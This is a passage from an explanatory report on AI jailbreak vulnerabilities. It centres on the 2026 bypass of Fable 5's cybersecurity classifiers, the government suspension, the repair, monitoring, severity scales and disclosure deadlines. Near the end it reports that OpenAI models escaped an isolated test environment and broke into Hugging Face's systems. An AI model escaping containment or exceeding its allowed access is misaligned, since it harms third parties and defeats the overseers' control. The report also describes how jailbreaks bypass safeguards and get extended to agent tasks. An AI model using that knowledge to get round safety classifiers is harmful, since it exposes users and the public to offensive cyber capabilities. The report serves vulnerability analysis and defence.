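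Later work supports the idea within those limits. Piet and colleagues' weekly retraining kept up with gradual change in jailbreaks but not with unfamiliar kinds of automated attack. AutoDojo's attacker resumed its search each time a detector learned its previous wordings. Attackers have also become faster. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that in February 2026 the UK institute developed an automated way to refine jailbreaks using only a system's responses. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The percentages from 2024 therefore measure how well a filter can catch new attacks of a kind it has already seen, and probably overstate how long a repair would hold against a capable attacker today.

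### What Anthropic knew when it released Fable 5

Fable 5 went through every stage from release to repair in 22 days. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. The classifiers mattered because the model had unusual abilities. According to Fortune (2026), Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK institute uses to test hacking skills.

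Anthropic reported at launch that outside participants in a bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but that the UK institute had made progress towards one during a brief first round of testing. CNAS, citing the document Anthropic published with the model, makes this progress sound more substantial. It says the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

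Three days after the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) still maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The accounts are compatible if the institute's method worked only for some kinds of request. Even so, one skilled team's quick progress is more worrying than 1,000 unsuccessful hours are reassuring, because the people who spent those hours varied in skill.

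Several of Fable 5's weaknesses were therefore not zero-days on 9 June. Anthropic knew about the institute's jailbreak, so if it still worked at release, it was a known unpatched vulnerability. The company also expected Fable 5 to have narrow jailbreaks, because it believed every safeguard in the industry did, and it expected someone to find a universal one eventually. But its engineers couldn't tell from these general expectations which requests would get through.

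Amazon researchers then found a gap that seems to have been new to Anthropic. It met the practical test for a zero-day, because learning about it gave the company something specific to do. But some critics deny that it was a vulnerability.

### Three days online and nearly three weeks offline

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By 12 June | US officials learn of the Amazon researchers' report |
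| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

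The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Suspending access to the models three days after the launch contained the bypass completely, but it also cut off every other use of them. The writer Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, raised the concern that it also shut out the UK institute, one of the main outside testers of Anthropic's safeguards. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Such controls would let a company comply with a similar order without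 disconnecting everyone, but they would not stop an attacker who was a US citizen.

The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks wrote that the government had warned Anthropic of a jailbreak and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A White House official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort" after hours of appeals.

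Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a similar complaint from a senior official, who thought the company hadn't taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic told the outlet that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic also objected that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. If so, the company was asked to fix a flaw before it had the written details that engineers normally use to reproduce one, although it had by then reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

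### The new classifier

Anthropic fixed the gap by training a classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker who can keep retrying will eventually get past a filter with a 1% miss rate, but Anthropic says the few answers that may still get through aren't detailed enough to help with an attack.

This repair addresses one exploit. The 99% resembles Peng and colleagues' figure for attacks of the same kind, and Anthropic gave no figure for altered versions. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extremely strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to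 "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic expects to reduce these false positives later, but didn't publish how many there were.

### How serious the bypass was

Sacks described the safeguards as the barrier between the public model and the unrestricted one, so the government worried that a way past them might give anybody the hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials could not have known within three days how far the bypass extended. That uncertainty is a reasonable argument for a short pause, but it doesn't show that the bypass was dangerous, and the argument weakens as testing produces evidence.

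Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It argued that the request fell within its "safety margin" of probably harmless requests.

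Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, went further. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the behaviour as ordinary defensive work, in which a model repairs faulty code and helps test the repair. Anthropic had privately shared the report with her to get her opinion. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026).

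Part of this disagreement is about where the boundary lies. Anthropic later published lists of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. They classify repairing simple or already identified flaws as benign, and developing exploits as a high-risk activity that the classifiers should normally stop. A script that tests a repair may have to trigger the original flaw, so it is useful to a defender but might also help an attacker. Under these lists, the one demonstration seems closer to a real failure of the safeguards than the other findings, even if weaker models could have written it.

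The Amazon tests also left open whether the same method could have made Fable 5 find flaws that only a Mythos model can find. Moussouris says the tests used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. Other models succeeded on the same material, which shows that these particular results gave attackers little.

Zvi proposed an experiment that would answer this. Testers would take real, unpatched code containing a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who didn't know where the flaw was would then try to exploit the code, some with Fable 5 using the reported method and others with the weaker models. If Fable 5 did no better than the weaker models, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. This experiment would be more useful than arguing over the word "jailbreak", and it would have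 been a sensible part of triage.

On the available evidence, the bypass had only minor effects, and a worldwide shutdown seems disproportionate. The argument for the government's position depends on other effects that nobody had yet ruled out.

Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. The new classifier partly supports that prediction. It blocks the reported technique almost every time, so some kind of fix was possible, but the extra false alarms affect people writing and debugging code.

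### What monitoring contributed

Anthropic had described monitoring as part of its plan for Fable 5. Safeguards would make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop, and monitoring would detect and shut down any attack that succeeded. The 30-day retention rule was partly meant to help the company investigate new jailbreaks.

Researchers found the bypass by looking for it, and somebody told the government. Anthropic did not credit monitoring with the discovery in its statement of 12 June or in its later account. This is weak evidence that the monitors were poor. Requests to repair code are among the most common prompts from programmers, so a monitor looking for unusual prompts would have been unlikely to flag these. There were also at most three days in which monitoring could have detected the bypass.

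Once it had a description of the technique, Anthropic could search its retained records of recent traffic for other people who had used it, and so learn whether the flaw had ever led to an attack. Its account of the repair includes no results from such a search. The case shows how outside researchers can find a flaw that testing before release missed, but it provides almost no evidence of how well monitoring would have detected the flaw without them.

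### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

One reason triage went badly is that the industry had no agreed way to score a jailbreak. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale, which it was developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on four things:

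- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. In the company's example, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would be serious. The same behaviour today would score zero because every scanner can detect the flaw. Reviewers may raise a score, for example when a jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to patch, but they may not lower it.

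The rule about existing tools makes sense, since an attacker gains little from unlocking something that is freely available. It would also have made the Amazon bypass informational if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right and complete. The scale can't settle the dispute over that comparison, because the first score depends on whether the comparison holds. A developer also has an interest in low scores for its own product.

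CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and test them on other companies' models. CNAS's criteria are similar to Anthropic's but add the length of task for which a jailbreak works. This addition would capture the UK institute's progress from single exchanges to long agent tasks, which makes a jailbreak much more useful to an attacker.

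Anthropic has since opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and that it would begin temporary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

### A jailbreak marked as resolved

Reporting a vulnerability is of little use if the repair doesn't last. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news article of 5 December, relays a security researcher's complaint and links to IEEE Spectrum as the source. In July, the researcher and collaborators at Carnegie Mellon's CERT described seven jailbreaks of language models, two of which worked on Claude. The researcher says Anthropic marked both reports as "resolved". Shortly before the company went public, the researcher retried one of the two, called Inception, and found that the same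 prompts still worked. According to the researcher, Anthropic did not reply to messages about it.

This is one person's secondhand account, and a single retest is weak evidence of how reliably the jailbreak works or which safeguards were active. If the account is right, the flaw was a known unpatched vulnerability, and the "resolved" label was worse than no label because it gave the company a reason to stop looking. This could have happened innocently, for example if the developer blocked the exploit in one model and lost the protection when it released the next. That risk is another reason to keep old attacks and rerun them on every version.

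The jailbreak may be older than July. CERT Coordination Center's public note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) also describes a jailbreak called Inception and lists Claude among the affected services. The shared name doesn't prove that the two jailbreaks are the same. If they are, Anthropic had more than a year and a half to deal with it.

### Deadlines for disclosure

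Finders often set a deadline and publish the flaw if the vendor misses it, to keep vendors from leaving flaws unrepaired indefinitely. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the deadlines the company sets when its staff and models find bugs in other people's software, starting with bugs it reports from 1 January 2027.

| | Until the end of 2026 | From 2027 |
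|---|---|---|
| Publication of high-severity and critical bugs | After 90 days | After 30 days |
| Publication of other bugs | After 90 days | After 45 days |
| Approach to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Full technical details once a patch is available | After 45 days | After 30 days |
| Publication of bugs that attackers are already using | After 7 days | After 7 days |

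Anthropic gives two reasons. AI can help maintainers write fixes faster, and it also makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same bug. The second reason matters because a long deadline protects users only while the bug is likely to stay secret. To use invented numbers, if there is a 0.1% chance each day that another person finds the bug, the chance over 90 days is about 9%. At 2% a day, it is about 84% over 90 days and still about 45% over 30.

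A shorter deadline can also do harm if most people haven't installed the fix by then. The company says it will agree on longer timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical standards, and will include a patch or mitigation with its reports where it can. Volunteers who maintain free software may still struggle to meet a 30-day deadline.

None of these deadlines applies to a jailbreak reported in Claude. The argument about rediscovery applies to jailbreaks too, since a wording that one researcher finds may occur to another, and many attackers now have automated help. But a similar deadline for model developers would be harder to define. Anthropic blocked the reported Fable 5 technique in under three weeks, within a 30-day limit, but didn't remove the model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks and doesn't expect to. A workable deadline would have to cover the specific exploit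 and perhaps close variants. The finder would also have to retest the exploit, so that "resolved" meant it had stopped working.

### Incidents and vulnerabilities

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to a November 2026 summary by the trade publication The Paypers. A company subject to both will probably have to organise its procedures around the 72-hour limit.

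A vulnerability is a condition that would allow an incident to happen, whether or not one has. EchoLeak, for example, was a serious vulnerability with no known attack, so there was no incident to report. The Amazon bypass was probably similar. Nobody has publicly linked it to an attack, so a law that covers only incidents might not have required a report, even though the government thought the flaw serious enough to take the model offline.

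A vulnerability and an incident can also occur together. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by using a zero-day vulnerability in it, and had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Repairing the vulnerability would not undo the break-in, and Hugging Face would still need to find out what the models had reached.

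OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its old test records for break-ins. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, reports three. The records already existed, but the incidents went unreported until someone had a reason to look for them. A 72-hour deadline can speed up a report once a developer knows about an incident, but it doesn't help a developer find incidents that its monitoring missed.
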